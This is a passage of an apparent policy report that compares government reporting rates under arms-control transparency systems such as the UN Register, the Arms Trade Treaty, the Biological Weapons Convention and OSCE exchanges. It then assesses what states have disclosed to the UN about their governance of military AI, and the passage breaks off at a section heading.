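Suppose a reader thinks that 20 per cent of states are secretly building up their forces and the other 80 per cent are restrained. Each year, 60 per cent of the restrained states and 20 per cent of those building up submit reports. These figures are invented to show how a reader might reason about a state without knowing which group it belongs to.

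Out of 100 states, 80 are restrained and 20 are building up. Of these, 48 of the restrained states report, as do four of those building up. Four of the 52 reporting states are therefore building up, or about 8 per cent, compared with 16 of the 48 that do not report, or 33 per cent. A reader who knew only that 20 per cent of all states were building up would suspect a state less if it reported and more if it did not.

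These changes depend on how the reporting rates of the two groups compare:

| Restrained states that report | States building up that report | Suspicion after a return | Suspicion after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20% | 8% | 33% |
| 30% | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

In the second row, both groups report half as often as in the first. A return is as reassuring as before, but silence is less suspicious, because most restrained states are now silent too. In the third row, both groups are equally likely to report, so the reader learns nothing from whether a state reports.

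The real rates are unknown, but there are reasons to think the gap between them is small. A state that arms itself from its own factories can still file a nil report, and one that imports may disclose only what its suppliers have already reported. Iran filed returns for each of the Register's first five years, often very late, and its figures always exactly matched those its suppliers had already reported, according to Chalmers and Greene. Many restrained states, meanwhile, don't report because no official has filled in the form.

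The calculation also covers only what a reader learns from the fact that a state reported. The contents of the report can matter much more. If a state reports buying 200 tanks, its openness about the purchase will probably not reassure a neighbour.

### Why suspicion has not forced states to report

The idea that readers should treat silence as bad news comes from the economics of disclosure. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers who know the quality of their goods will reveal it even if no law requires it, because buyers will assume the worst about any seller who stays quiet.

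To apply the argument to arms, suppose four states have bought 0, 10, 20 and 30 tanks, and a neighbour knows these four numbers but not which state bought how many. If none of them reports, the neighbour assumes an average of 15 for each. The state that bought none can improve its reputation by saying so. The average for the other three then rises to 20, which gives the state that bought 10 a reason to report. That leaves two silent states with an average of 25, so the state that bought 20 reports as well. The neighbour now knows that the last state bought 30.

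If governments behaved this way, states with nothing to declare would be the first to report and the last to stop, because their returns would look the most reassuring. Instead, they stopped reporting to the Register in the largest numbers. Nil reports made up 59 per cent of returns on average in 2000–2003 but only 10 per cent for 2020, according to the expert group's figures that Holtom and colleagues cite. Applied to the 124 returns for 2001 and about 40 for 2020, those shares suggest that nil reports fell from roughly 73 to four, accounting for most of the decline, while returns with something to declare fell from about 51 to 36.

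Many of these states stopped reporting partly because they had nobody to reassure. A small Caribbean country with no hostile neighbour gains little by announcing that it has bought no tanks, so even a short form may seem too much trouble. Their absence also makes a missing report harder to interpret, because a government hiding a purchase now looks the same as dozens that bought nothing.

The theory also assumes that readers know a silent state could have reported, and that they can believe the states that do report. The Register may not meet either condition, because some ministries lack the staff or data to report, and nobody verifies the returns. In a market, a seller that lies about its goods may face penalties, and the buyer may discover the lie after the sale. A false Register return carries no penalty, and it may go unnoticed if the other party to the transfer does not report.

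States also differ in what they want to hide. A seller always wants its goods to look better than they are, but a government may want its forces to look weaker or stronger depending on who is watching. A state with few tanks may prefer its rival to overestimate them, while one with many may publicise them to deter an attack. A silent state could therefore have very few weapons or a great many, and its neighbour cannot safely infer which.

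Suspicion of a government that doesn't report puts pressure on it only if someone acts on that suspicion. In the economic theory of disclosure, buyers who distrust a seller that withholds information pay less or go elsewhere, but arms suppliers have mostly continued to sell to states that don't report. Saudi Arabia, for example, has remained one of the largest importers without ever filing a return.

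## How binding, confidential and regional reporting systems compare

Several other systems receive reports from a larger share of the states expected to report than the Register does. The Register's rate for 2024 is 39 per cent. The Arms Trade Treaty, whose parties have a legal duty to report, has received 69 per cent of the reports due for that year. A confidential exchange of military data among the 57 OSCE states has the highest rate, at 89 per cent.

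These systems differ from the Register in several ways, so a higher reporting rate alone doesn't show which difference caused it. Comparing the same states across two systems, or one group of states over time, gives better evidence. That evidence suggests that a legal duty to report matters less than the overall rates imply, and that governments sometimes keep reports confidential even when they are willing to publish much of the same information elsewhere.

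### The same states under two systems

The Arms Trade Treaty is the closest comparison, because its reports cover nearly the same data as the Register and have the same deadline. By March 2019, 54 of the 89 parties (61 per cent) that owed a treaty report for 2017 had filed one, while only 48 of the 193 UN members (25 per cent) had filed a Register return for 2017.

It would be a mistake to credit the legal duty with the whole gap of 36 points. States choose whether to join the treaty, and a government that dislikes disclosing its arms deals can stay out. The parties were therefore likelier to report in the first place, as their record with the voluntary Register suggests:

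| Year the data describe | Parties reporting to the treaty | Parties reporting to the Register | Other UN members reporting to the Register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 54 of 89 (61%) | At least 36 of 89 (40%) | At most 12 of 104 (12%) |
| 2024 | 72 of 113 (64%) | 62 of 112 (55%) | 6 of 81 (7%) |

The 2017 figure of 36 leaves out the 18 states that reported only to the treaty. The other 12 Register returns that year came from states outside the treaty or from parties that had skipped their treaty report. The 2024 figures come from the lists that Stohl and Bramlett compiled in October 2025. The Register columns omit Palestine, which is not a UN member.

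Among parties to the treaty, the gap between binding and voluntary reporting rates was at most 21 percentage points for 2017 and about nine for 2024. The 2017 figure is the better guide because UNODA had not yet begun to reuse treaty reports as Register returns.

Even the 2017 gap may misstate the effect of the legal duty. Some parties may have skipped the Register because they had already given the treaty's secretariat the same figures, which would exaggerate the effect. Others may have filed with the Register only because the treaty had made them collect the data, which would hide part of it. A better test would compare each state's Register record before and after it joined the treaty.

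By October 2025, Estonia, Lebanon, Moldova, San Marino and Suriname had reported their 2024 transfers to the voluntary Register but not to the treaty, which makes reporting compulsory. Lebanon and San Marino had never filed an annual treaty report, although five were due from Lebanon and nine from San Marino.

### Ten years of a legal duty

By 27 August 2026, the treaty's secretariat had received 70 of the 115 reports due for 2025, or 61 per cent. The rate for 2015, the first year of reporting, is now 87 per cent. This looks like a steep decline, but late reports keep raising the figures for earlier years. The slides by Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, allow a fairer comparison, because they also give the rate at the first annual conference after each deadline:

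| Year the data describe | Rate at the first conference | Rate in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 72% | 87% |
| 2017 | 54% | 75% |
| 2020 | 54% | 75% |
| 2022 | 58% | 73% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | 61% | 61% |

The share of parties that had reported by the same point in each reporting cycle fell sharply in the first two years and has stayed between 54 and 64 per cent since. Most parties miss the deadline, and 41 per cent reported on time for 2025.

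The treaty's membership has also changed. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) shows that, by March 2026, 83 per cent of the 61 parties that already owed a report for 2015 had reported for 2024, compared with 68 per cent of all parties. This implies that only about half of the 52 parties that joined later had reported. The secretariat points out that many newer parties have no established system for controlling arms transfers, so they may have few records to report from.

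The early members' reporting rate has therefore hardly fallen from its 2015 level of 87 per cent. Stohl and Bramlett found that 49 of the 53 parties that reported for 2015 also reported for 2023. The Register, by contrast, lost more than two-thirds of its participants after peaking in its tenth year. The treaty reached its own tenth year only in 2024, so it is too early to conclude that a legal duty prevents the kind of decline that the Register had in its second and third decades.

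The duty to report has had little effect on some of the smallest and poorest parties. In October 2025, 23 parties had never filed an annual report, and 17 were least developed countries or small island states. Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines each owed ten reports. The Central African Republic and Togo have since filed their first, according to *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), a statement by Control Arms, a coalition of campaign groups. Poverty or small size does not make reporting impossible, since nine such states, including Benin, Lesotho and Palau, reported on time for 2024.

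The treaty's working group responds to missing reports with reminders and offers of help. Its recommendations for 2026 mention a fund and a database that matches donors with states needing assistance, but no penalty. A party that ignores its legal duty to report therefore risks little more than embarrassment at the annual conference.

Some of the help has not met states' needs. Thirteen states used the secretariat's online form to report for 2018, but only six did for 2025. In a survey that 20 parties answered, officials mostly blamed low use on a lack of awareness or training and said they preferred a document they could edit offline. In Cameroon, SIPRI instead worked with the government on a manual for compiling the report. This deals with a harder problem than filling in the form, because the figures may be scattered across several ministries.

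The treaty also requires each party to file an "initial report" describing its laws and procedures in its first year as a party, and to update it when the rules change. Of the 116 states that owe one, 94 (81 per cent) have filed it. Only eight have ever updated theirs, and more than half of the initial reports are over nine years old, a researcher said at the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026). More governments have described their rules once than report every year, but readers can't tell whether an old description is still accurate.

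### Reports that only other governments can read

The share of annual treaty reports that governments made available only to the other parties rose from 8 per cent for 2015 to 35 per cent for 2020, and was 30 per cent for 2025. Between 2015 and 2024, the number of parties required to report grew from 61 to 113, but the number of public reports stayed at roughly 50.

Restricting reports to other parties is reasonable if it brings in governments that would otherwise not report, since those parties at least learn something. Ten of the states that restricted their 2024 report had never made one public, including Brazil, China, Nigeria and the Philippines. Some of them might not have reported under the treaty if publication had been compulsory.

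However, Brazil and China are also among ten governments that restricted their treaty reports for 2024 but filed public Register returns for the same year. Cyprus restricted its treaty report and published a nil return. Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some of these governments want to hide their small-arms exports, which parties must report under the treaty but not to the Register. That can be only part of the explanation, because eight of the ten published some small-arms data in the Register, and three of those included exports.

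Eight governments that restricted their 2024 reports had published earlier ones. Unless they would otherwise have stopped reporting, the option of confidentiality left the public with less information without increasing the number of governments that report under the treaty. Finland and Greece have returned to publishing after restricting their reports.

The treaty lets governments leave out information for commercial or security reasons, so a government with one sensitive deal doesn't need to restrict its whole report. Of the 50 parties that published reports for 2024, 15 indicated that they had left information out. Poland left out its donations to Ukraine. The Netherlands listed F-16 combat aircraft for Ukraine without the number, and Australia gave the value of the armed drones it had sent there but not how many.

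These omissions and restrictions make the treaty's reporting rate a poor measure of what outsiders learn. The ATT Monitor, a research project that assesses the reports each year, calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if it meets five conditions:

- The government has published it.
- It separates weapons by type.
- It names the buyers and suppliers.
- It gives the number of items or their value.
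- It makes clear whether the figures describe authorised or actual transfers.

In the treaty's first year, almost half of the reports met this standard. For 2024 only 26 parties did, or 23 per cent of those that owed a report, the lowest level the project has recorded. Part of the fall comes from restricted reports, which fail the first condition whatever they contain. But reports have also become less detailed on average, according to the project's researchers.

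### The rise in biological weapons returns

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying compliance. Since 1987 its parties have instead exchanged annual reports on subjects such as laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease and vaccine plants. They called the exchange "politically binding" when they set it up in 1986. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) reports that they still disagree about whether this obliges them to take part or merely encourages them.

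Only 17 parties filed in the first round, and no more than half of the parties filed in any round before 2021. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives totals of 106 returns for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024. SIPRI counts 190 parties, two of which joined in 2025, so the 113 returns came from 60 per cent of the 188 parties at the end of 2024. This is close to the Arms Trade Treaty's reporting rate, although parties to the convention have no legal duty to file.

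At a meeting in August 2025, Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's small support unit, attributed the rise to outreach, largely funded by donations, and to greater interest among the parties, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Since 2022 the unit had run 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 parties. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

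Feakes also said that the first return is the hardest. A newcomer can make it easier by filing in stages, an approach Japan has promoted. BWPP (2023), a civil society project that follows the convention, gives the example of a state that submits only a summary of its legislation in the first year and adds other forms later.

Outreach probably explains much of the increase in returns, but not all of it. Returns had been rising since a small dip in 2017, several years before the training events that Feakes counted. The unit's new online platform explains less, because it opened in March 2024, after returns had passed 100, and only 30 of the 102 returns received by mid-August 2025 came through it.

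The unit surveyed about 60 national officials at a workshop in late 2024, and their answers help explain why training might work. Forty-two per cent had prepared returns for only one or two years. Nearly half had only a basic knowledge of the task or felt they needed significant help, and a third spent more than two weeks on the return. In many countries, the official responsible has no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), Bhutan told the August 2025 meeting that resources were a bigger obstacle than political will. Officials who attend a workshop are probably keener than average, so the survey may miss governments that don't want to report.

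The public can read only about a third of the returns. Shearer and colleagues found that 31 of the 104 states that filed in 2023 had published theirs, and the share in August 2025 was 35 per cent. Every party can read the rest, but few seem to. In the workshop survey, 7 per cent of the officials said they regularly looked at other states' returns, and 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever did.

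Independent researchers do much of the checking of Register returns, but they cannot see most returns under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the convention has no staff with a mandate to analyse the contents. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to build confidence. Shearer and colleagues conclude that the returns have not made a meaningful difference to confidence that parties are complying. More than three-quarters of the officials surveyed saw value in discussing the returns together.

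### Three exchanges among the same 57 states

The OSCE runs two confidential exchanges and one public one. Its members have made political commitments to take part in them, not legal ones. Wezeman and Wezeman give the numbers for 2023:

| Exchange | Who can read the reports | States that reported | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armed forces and major weapons | OSCE governments | 51 | 89% |
| Military budgets | OSCE governments | 46 | 81% |
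| Arms imports and exports | Anyone, since 2017 | 36 | 63% |

The pattern fits the idea that governments disclose more when only other governments can read what they report. The strongest evidence is the data on weapons already in service. Few states include these weapons in their Register returns, while 51 OSCE states exchanged information on their forces and major weapons confidentially. But that exchange is part of a wider agreement, the Vienna Document, which also lets governments inspect each other's forces. States may be more willing to share their data when they can check their neighbours' data in return.

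The low rate for arms transfers is weaker evidence, because governments also report these data elsewhere. For 2022, 40 of the 57 OSCE states filed a return with the UN Register and 36 reported to the OSCE. Seven reported only to the UN, and three only to the OSCE. Publicity cannot have deterred the seven from reporting to the OSCE, since they gave the UN much the same information for publication. The OSCE's smaller membership also did not produce more reports from these governments than the UN's worldwide request did.

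Participation in the OSCE's budget exchange has been steady, with 47 reports for 2020, 47 for 2021 and 46 for 2022. Some European governments that skipped the UN spending report for 2021 probably had the figures ready, because they had already sent budget data to the OSCE.

Wezeman and Wezeman list Russia's failure to report to the OSCE among the most notable gaps of 2023. A high overall reporting rate does little to reassure a government worried mainly about the Russian army. Russia's absence is also a small test of reciprocity, the idea that states report because their rivals do. If reciprocity were essential, other governments should have begun to withhold their data. The number of arms transfer reports did fall, from 40 to 36, but the budget exchange lost only one state, and one year is too short to settle the question.

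The Arms Trade Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention are not much better tests of reciprocity, because a party that files nothing can still read the other parties' restricted reports. This weakens the incentive to report. Under a stricter system, governments could read other states' reports only if they had filed their own.

### Reports on small-arms policy

UN members adopted the Programme of Action on small arms in 2001, a political agreement to fight the illicit trade in these weapons through better laws, marking, storage and tracing. States usually report on it every two years. UNODA counted 96 national reports in 2020, 90 in 2022 and 100 in 2024, the last from 52 per cent of UN members.

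The Programme thus has a higher reporting rate than the Register, even though it covers the same states and has no legal force. This may be because a report every two years is less work than one every year, and because officials can answer many of the questions by describing a law or procedure. It may also help that small arms are a more pressing danger than tanks in some regions.

Governments may well also make more effort to report when they expect to discuss the subject soon, although ten extra reports are only a modest increase. The 2024 reports preceded a conference that reviews the Programme every six years, and UNODA held five regional meetings to prepare for it. Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention had a small peak in 2016, which was also a review year.

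Of the 100 states that reported in 2024, 81 said they had procedures for marking weapons, but far fewer could supply data on results. Only 36 could collect information on weapons diverted from international transfers, and 21 had data on international requests to trace weapons.

### Which features go with higher rates

The table lists the systems from lowest to highest rate. "Political" means governments have made a commitment outside a treaty or, for the biological returns, without a legal duty.

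| System and period | Duty to report | Who can read the reports | States asked | Reports | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending report, 2025 round | None | Anyone | 193 | 66 | 34% |
| Register, data for 2024 | None | Anyone | 193 | 76 | 39% |
| Small-arms Programme of Action, 2024 | Political | Anyone | 193 | 100 | 52% |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 2024 | Political, disputed | Mostly governments only | 188 | 113 | 60% |
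| OSCE arms transfers, 2023 | Political | Anyone | 57 | 36 | 63% |
| Arms Trade Treaty, data for 2024 | Legal | Mostly anyone | 113 | 78 | 69% |
| OSCE military budgets, 2023 | Political | Governments only | 57 | 46 | 81% |
| Arms Trade Treaty, initial report | Legal, once | Mostly anyone | 116 | 94 | 81% |
| OSCE forces and weapons, 2023 | Political | Governments only | 57 | 51 | 89% |

States that have committed to report do so at a higher rate than states that are only asked to, but the commitment doesn't have to be legally binding. A political arrangement has the highest rate, and nearly a third of the reports that treaty parties were legally required to submit for 2024 are still missing.

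The effects of confidentiality and small membership are harder to separate. Both entirely confidential systems belong to the OSCE, whose members are mostly European and have exchanged military data for decades. The table has no global confidential system, and no small one outside the OSCE. Its nine rows are also not independent, because many of the same governments appear in all of them. The rates also measure different things. For example, parties have had up to a decade to file an initial report, while OSCE governments had one year to file theirs.

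Comparing a single system over time avoids some of these problems, because its members and rules stay roughly the same. Such comparisons give stronger evidence that direct help and prompting increase reporting than that a legal duty or confidentiality does. Returns rose under both the Register and the Biological Weapons Convention while officials were training governments and asking them to report, although neither system had made reporting compulsory or newly confidential. Feakes warned that the convention's gains could be reversed if the donations that pay for this work stop.

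## What states already disclose about their governance of military AI

By 11 April 2025, 31 of the UN's 193 member states had sent the Secretary-General their views on military AI. He published them in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025). These governments wrote mostly about principles every state should follow, and much less about what they do themselves.

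Nine states matter most here because they have large or technically advanced forces or lead the diplomacy: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, India, Israel, the Republic of Korea and the Netherlands. Eight replied. Two of those named a specific body that deals with military AI, and none reported how many systems were reviewed or refused, or how many accidents occurred.

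The UN had asked for opinions on "opportunities and challenges", so a reply without specifics is weak evidence that a government would refuse to give them. The replies are better evidence of what governments volunteer without being asked for specifics.

### The invitations so far

Governments have had at least five invitations to share something about military AI:

| Invitation | Who made it | What governments would share |
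| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | How they check that new weapons are lawful, if they wish |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | Their policies on military AI |
| Summits in 2023, 2024 and 2026 | The Netherlands, the Republic of Korea and Spain | Good practice and lessons learned |
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | General Assembly | Written views on opportunities and challenges |
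| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | General Assembly | Further views, at a three-day meeting |

The talks on autonomous weapons concern systems that could select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2019 the parties approved 11 guiding principles for such weapons. Some governments in the talks voluntarily describe how they carry out legal reviews, in which a state checks, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it.

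The Political Declaration is a set of non-binding commitments on military AI as a whole. It calls on endorsing states to be open about their policies. Lithuania and Italy, which support it, list legal reviews, oversight, rigorous testing and clearly defined uses among the Declaration's measures. Germany and Austria co-chair its working group on oversight.

The summits on responsible military AI have mostly produced statements of principle. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the Netherlands and 57 other countries agreed on a "Call to Action". The second, in Seoul in September 2024, ended with a "Blueprint for Action", which Italy says urges states to develop legal reviews and confidence-building measures. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain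 (REAIM)* (2026).

The General Assembly first took up military AI in late 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. In Resolution 79/239, it asked the Secretary-General to collect views, focusing on areas other than autonomous weapons, such as intelligence analysis and software that advises commanders. UNODA wrote to every member and observer state on 12 February 2025, giving them two months to reply. That year it also ran a series of dialogues, with Korean funding, where states could share what they knew (UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*).

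The five invitations are much looser than the requests for arms and spending data. None came with a standard form, a yearly deadline or a list of questions about a government's own rules and tests.

### The diplomatic position at the end of 2026

The Assembly's follow-up, resolution 80/58, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' summary of the meeting. Israel had voted for the 2024 resolution. Russia had welcomed its adoption but had said in its reply that it opposed moving the subject to new forums. More than five times as many states voted for the follow-up as had sent their views by the deadline. That gap is wider than the one between support for the Register and reporting to it.

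The meeting the resolution called for took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges and exchanges of information, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), written for the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. They reached no consensus, though most agreed that further consultations would be useful. Russia rejected any binding measure.

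The United States, which launched the Political Declaration, did not attend the first UN meeting of this kind. A few months earlier, by Klare's account, its forces had used the Maven Smart System, an AI program, to help identify targets in Iran during a war.

At talks on autonomous weapons, the parties to the convention agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiating a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could block negotiations.

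The conference chair, Julien Thöni, described the outcome as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument. Campaigners said the mandate had been watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because governments will now draft a text that may never be legally binding.

The Geneva decision covers only autonomous weapons, so it probably excludes programs that recommend targets to an officer who then decides whether to strike. Discussion of those programs continues in the General Assembly, which adopted the Korean and Dutch resolution on military AI for a third year in autumn 2026. The Korean government's notice, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), lists a "structured dialogue" among its subjects.

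A future exchange of information could take place within that dialogue. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), written after the June meeting, suggests that the Geneva exchanges could grow into a single forum on military AI. It also says this will be difficult, because many separate initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

### Who replied in 2025

Fifteen of the 31 replies came from Europe, including Russia and Ukraine. Eight came from Asia and Oceania, five from Latin America, and the other three from Egypt, Iran and Israel. No state in sub-Saharan Africa replied by the deadline. The European Union sent a separate reply. The count of 31 includes only replies that met the deadline. UNODA posts late replies on its website, so the final total may be higher.

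Egypt and Pakistan no longer report to the Register, yet both sent long, detailed views on military AI. Unlike a list of imported tanks, such views give a government a chance to influence future rules without revealing anything about its forces. The number of replies to a one-off request for opinions is therefore a poor guide to how many governments would report on their own practice every year.

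### What the nine states disclosed

The table shows what each of the nine states told the UN by the deadline about its own governance of military AI. "None" means the reply gave no such information, but the state may still have rules, tests or records.

| State | Replied | Responsible body | Binding rules | Test procedures | Figures on reviews, refusals or incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
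| United States | No | – | – | – | – |
| China | Yes | None | None | Proposes a testing system for states in general | None |
| Russia | Yes | None | Mentions national law and a 2022 concept paper, without details | Lists tests as one way to keep control | None |
| United Kingdom | Yes | None below the defence ministry | Names a 2024 instruction to defence staff | None | None |
| France | Yes | Defence Ethics Committee | None | Systems must pass a risk assessment at the design stage, with later checks | None |
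| India | Yes | None | None | Is developing an evaluation framework | None |
| Israel | Yes | None | None | None | None |
| Republic of Korea | Yes | Defence Data and AI Committee and two ministry offices | None | Supports rigorous testing in general | None |
| Netherlands | Yes | None | None | Wants states to test systems before use | None |

Korea gave the clearest account of who is in charge. Its defence ministry set up a data policy division in 2022 and an AI policy team in 2025. In 2024 it created the Defence Data and AI Committee, which it calls its highest body for deliberation and decisions on the subject. The French committee has the narrower task of considering the ethical problems that new defence technologies raise. France did not tell the UN whether the committee can stop a project.

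Russia and the United Kingdom came closest to naming rules that bind their own forces. Russia stated that its law takes full account of the 2019 principles on autonomous weapons and that its armed forces have had a concept paper on AI weapons since 2022, but it quoted neither. The United Kingdom cited *Dependable artificial intelligence (AI) in defence*, a November 2024 instruction to staff on how to apply the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles. It described the instruction's purpose but not the steps project teams must follow.

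France was the most specific of the eight on testing. It called for a risk analysis during a system's design, a classification based on how critical the system's functions are, and repeat checks at intervals that depend on the stakes. It also called for a new legal review when an added component might significantly change what a weapon does. But France presented these as key principles and measures, and did not say which office carries out the checks or whether any system has been through them.

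None of the eight governments gave even simple figures on its reviews of AI systems. A government could report, to take an invented example, that it reviewed 14 systems last year, sent three back for changes and rejected one. This would show that a review can lead to a refusal without revealing what any of the systems does.

### Principles and practice

Much of the text in the replies contains no factual claims about the government that wrote it. Israel writes that senior officials should oversee AI with serious consequences, but this is a recommendation to all states, and a reader cannot tell from it whether Israeli officials do so. Korea makes a factual claim about itself when it writes that it set up a committee in 2024, and another government can ask what the committee has decided.

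Five examples show how much the replies differ in this respect:

| What the government told the UN | What a reader learns about that government |
| --- | --- |
| Israel: states should take steps such as legal reviews | That it supports legal reviews |
| Netherlands: reliable testing can find problems before deployment | That it values testing |
| India: it is developing a framework with five principles | That work was under way in April 2025 |
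| Spain: it applies risk assessment and audits in each phase of a system's life | What it says it does, without cases or results |
| Republic of Korea: it created a top-level committee in 2024 | Which body to ask |

Spain is outside the group of nine but gave one of the fullest accounts. Its defence ministry has had an AI strategy since 2023, with seven principles, and wants a way to switch off any system that behaves unexpectedly. Spain also argued that testers should assess a system under heavy load and in a different setting from the one in which developers trained it. Testing in a different setting matters because software that works well on familiar data can fail on a battlefield that looks different. But the ministry was still writing its standards and good-practice guide, so part of the reply describes plans.

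Several governments disclosed more about what they use AI for than about how they control it. France named an acoustic analysis system that filters sound for human operators, a translation system that works without a network connection, and a tool for training pilots. Korea described a pilot project to protect a peacekeeping camp in South Sudan. Germany mentioned software that helps its staff detect crises early.

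None of these systems chooses targets. Japan was unusual in listing target detection and identification among seven fields in which its defence ministry prioritises AI, but it named no system. Ukraine, which was at war, wrote that it develops and uses military AI only to defend itself, but gave no example. Governments gave the least detail about the systems that would be of greatest interest to a rival, as with missiles in the Register.

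The wording of the request explains some of these gaps. A diplomat with two months to write about opportunities and challenges has little reason to ask the defence ministry how many systems failed their tests. A form with direct questions would probably get more answers about bodies and rules, since several governments described those without being asked, but it is less likely to produce figures. The United Kingdom and Spain both wrote at length about their safeguards but gave no figures on how well these had worked.

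### What governments publish at home

A government that tells the UN little may still have published a good deal. The United States sent no reply by the deadline and has the emptiest row in the table above, but its defence department had published a revised directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. It describes a procedure more precisely than most of the replies do.

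Other governments referred the UN to documents they had already issued:

- Norway summarised its 2023 AI strategy for the defence sector. It requires people to know who may decide to use a system and who answers for the result.
- Japan cited a policy of July 2024 on the use of AI by its defence ministry.
- Singapore set out four national principles, announced in 2021, under which developers should document how they built a system so that others can understand it.

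More governments have adopted such strategies, according to a United Nations report on science and technology. These governments' first reports on their rules might need little more than a summary and a copy of the document. Having the documents in one place would still help readers, who now have to know that each one exists and where to find it.

Published strategies and instructions describe only what staff should do. To learn whether staff do it, a reader would need records of reviews, test results or accidents, and an audit by someone outside the project would be better still.

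Allies also exchange some information among themselves. Germany belongs to the AI Partnership for Defence, a group of like-minded states that compares practice on AI ethics. Spain works with a NATO board on data and AI and has circulated a NATO toolkit that helps officials assess whether a system meets the alliance's principles. These arrangements may produce more detailed information than anything at the UN, but they do not reassure rivals outside the group.

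### Proposals for a regular exchange

Several governments used their replies to suggest that states should share information regularly, or at least more often. They did not all have the same information in mind:

| Who proposed it | What states would share | Reason | Limit or doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan | Voluntary information for a UN catalogue of military AI capabilities and risks, and perhaps later a register | Better-informed policy and timely knowledge of new capabilities | Would rather use existing forums for now |
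| Norway | National strategies and policy documents | Common understanding and trust | None stated |
| Indonesia | Policies, lessons learned and capabilities | Accountability and confidence | Capabilities only "where appropriate" |
| Russia | Practical steps to apply the 2019 principles at home | Confidence and transparency | Opposes new forums |
| Secretary-General | Measures designed region by region | Regional bodies know local conditions | None stated |

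Pakistan's proposal is the closest to the Register. The Secretary-General would report regularly to the Assembly's disarmament committee, using information states volunteered, and the committee could set up a working group to negotiate a "United Nations register on military applications of AI". But a list of capabilities would depend on the information governments are least willing to give. An entry would also be hard to define, because a software update can change what a weapon does without changing the number of weapons.

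Norway is asking for much less, since a government that has published a strategy has already decided that rivals may read it. But the documents collected through the exchange might all repeat the same principles, and readers would then learn little about practice. Chile suggested adding consultations on good practice and lessons learned, which would let other governments ask what a strategy means in a particular case.

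States would disagree about the wording of a common reporting form. Russia objects to terms such as "meaningful human control", "reliability" and "explainability", which it considers politicised and without legal meaning. Iran wants to replace "responsible" with "peaceful". Mexico warned against reading "responsible" as acceptance of autonomous military AI. The Netherlands and Indonesia both favour human control, but the Netherlands thinks the right amount depends on the case, while Indonesia wants states to agree on what "meaningful" control requires in practice.

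Plainer questions might avoid part of this dispute. Russia would probably refuse to explain how it ensures meaningful human control, but it does say in its reply that it wants a human operator or "an upper-level control system" to be able to intervene and switch an AI weapon off. Since a control system need not be a person, a neighbour learns more from this than from a general promise to keep humans in control. Russia also says that the official who assigns the task and gives the order is responsible for the weapon's use. Governments that disagree about the principles could still give useful replies if a form included the questions "Who can switch the system off?" and "Who answers for its use?"

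Definitions would still complicate reporting. Israel pointed out that people understand "artificial intelligence" differently, and Russia noted that international law has no agreed definition of AI weapons. Officials can weigh and measure a tank, but two ministries could disagree about whether a navigation program counts as AI. The problem would be smaller if states described their rules, because each state could explain which systems its rules cover.

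Governments also disagree about the forum. Russia prefers the expert group on autonomous weapons, where any state can block a decision. Egypt objects that not all states belong to the convention behind that group, and wants a single process under the UN. Singapore would support a working group open to every member state. All three positions have some merit. The expert group already has principles that governments could report on, but a worldwide exchange would need a body that every government can join.

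Some states want binding rules and may see a voluntary exchange as a way to postpone them. El Salvador also wants binding rules, but it argued that the technology is moving faster than international law, and that a non-binding approach based on responsible behaviour could prepare the ground for legal commitments.

Russia's stated objection at the June 2026 meeting was to binding measures, and a voluntary exchange would not be binding. Its reply is compatible with an exchange that stays within existing forums and avoids the terms Russia rejects. The American position is harder to judge because the United States did not reply by the 2025 deadline or attend the meeting.

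## What the arms record predicts for reporting on military AI

If the United Nations asked every member state each year how it governs military AI, about 60 would probably answer in an early round. Ten or fewer would give figures on accidents or refused systems, and the United States and Russia would probably not answer. The UN has never made such a request, so these estimates are based on what governments did when it asked them for something similar.

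### From the Register's rate to a forecast

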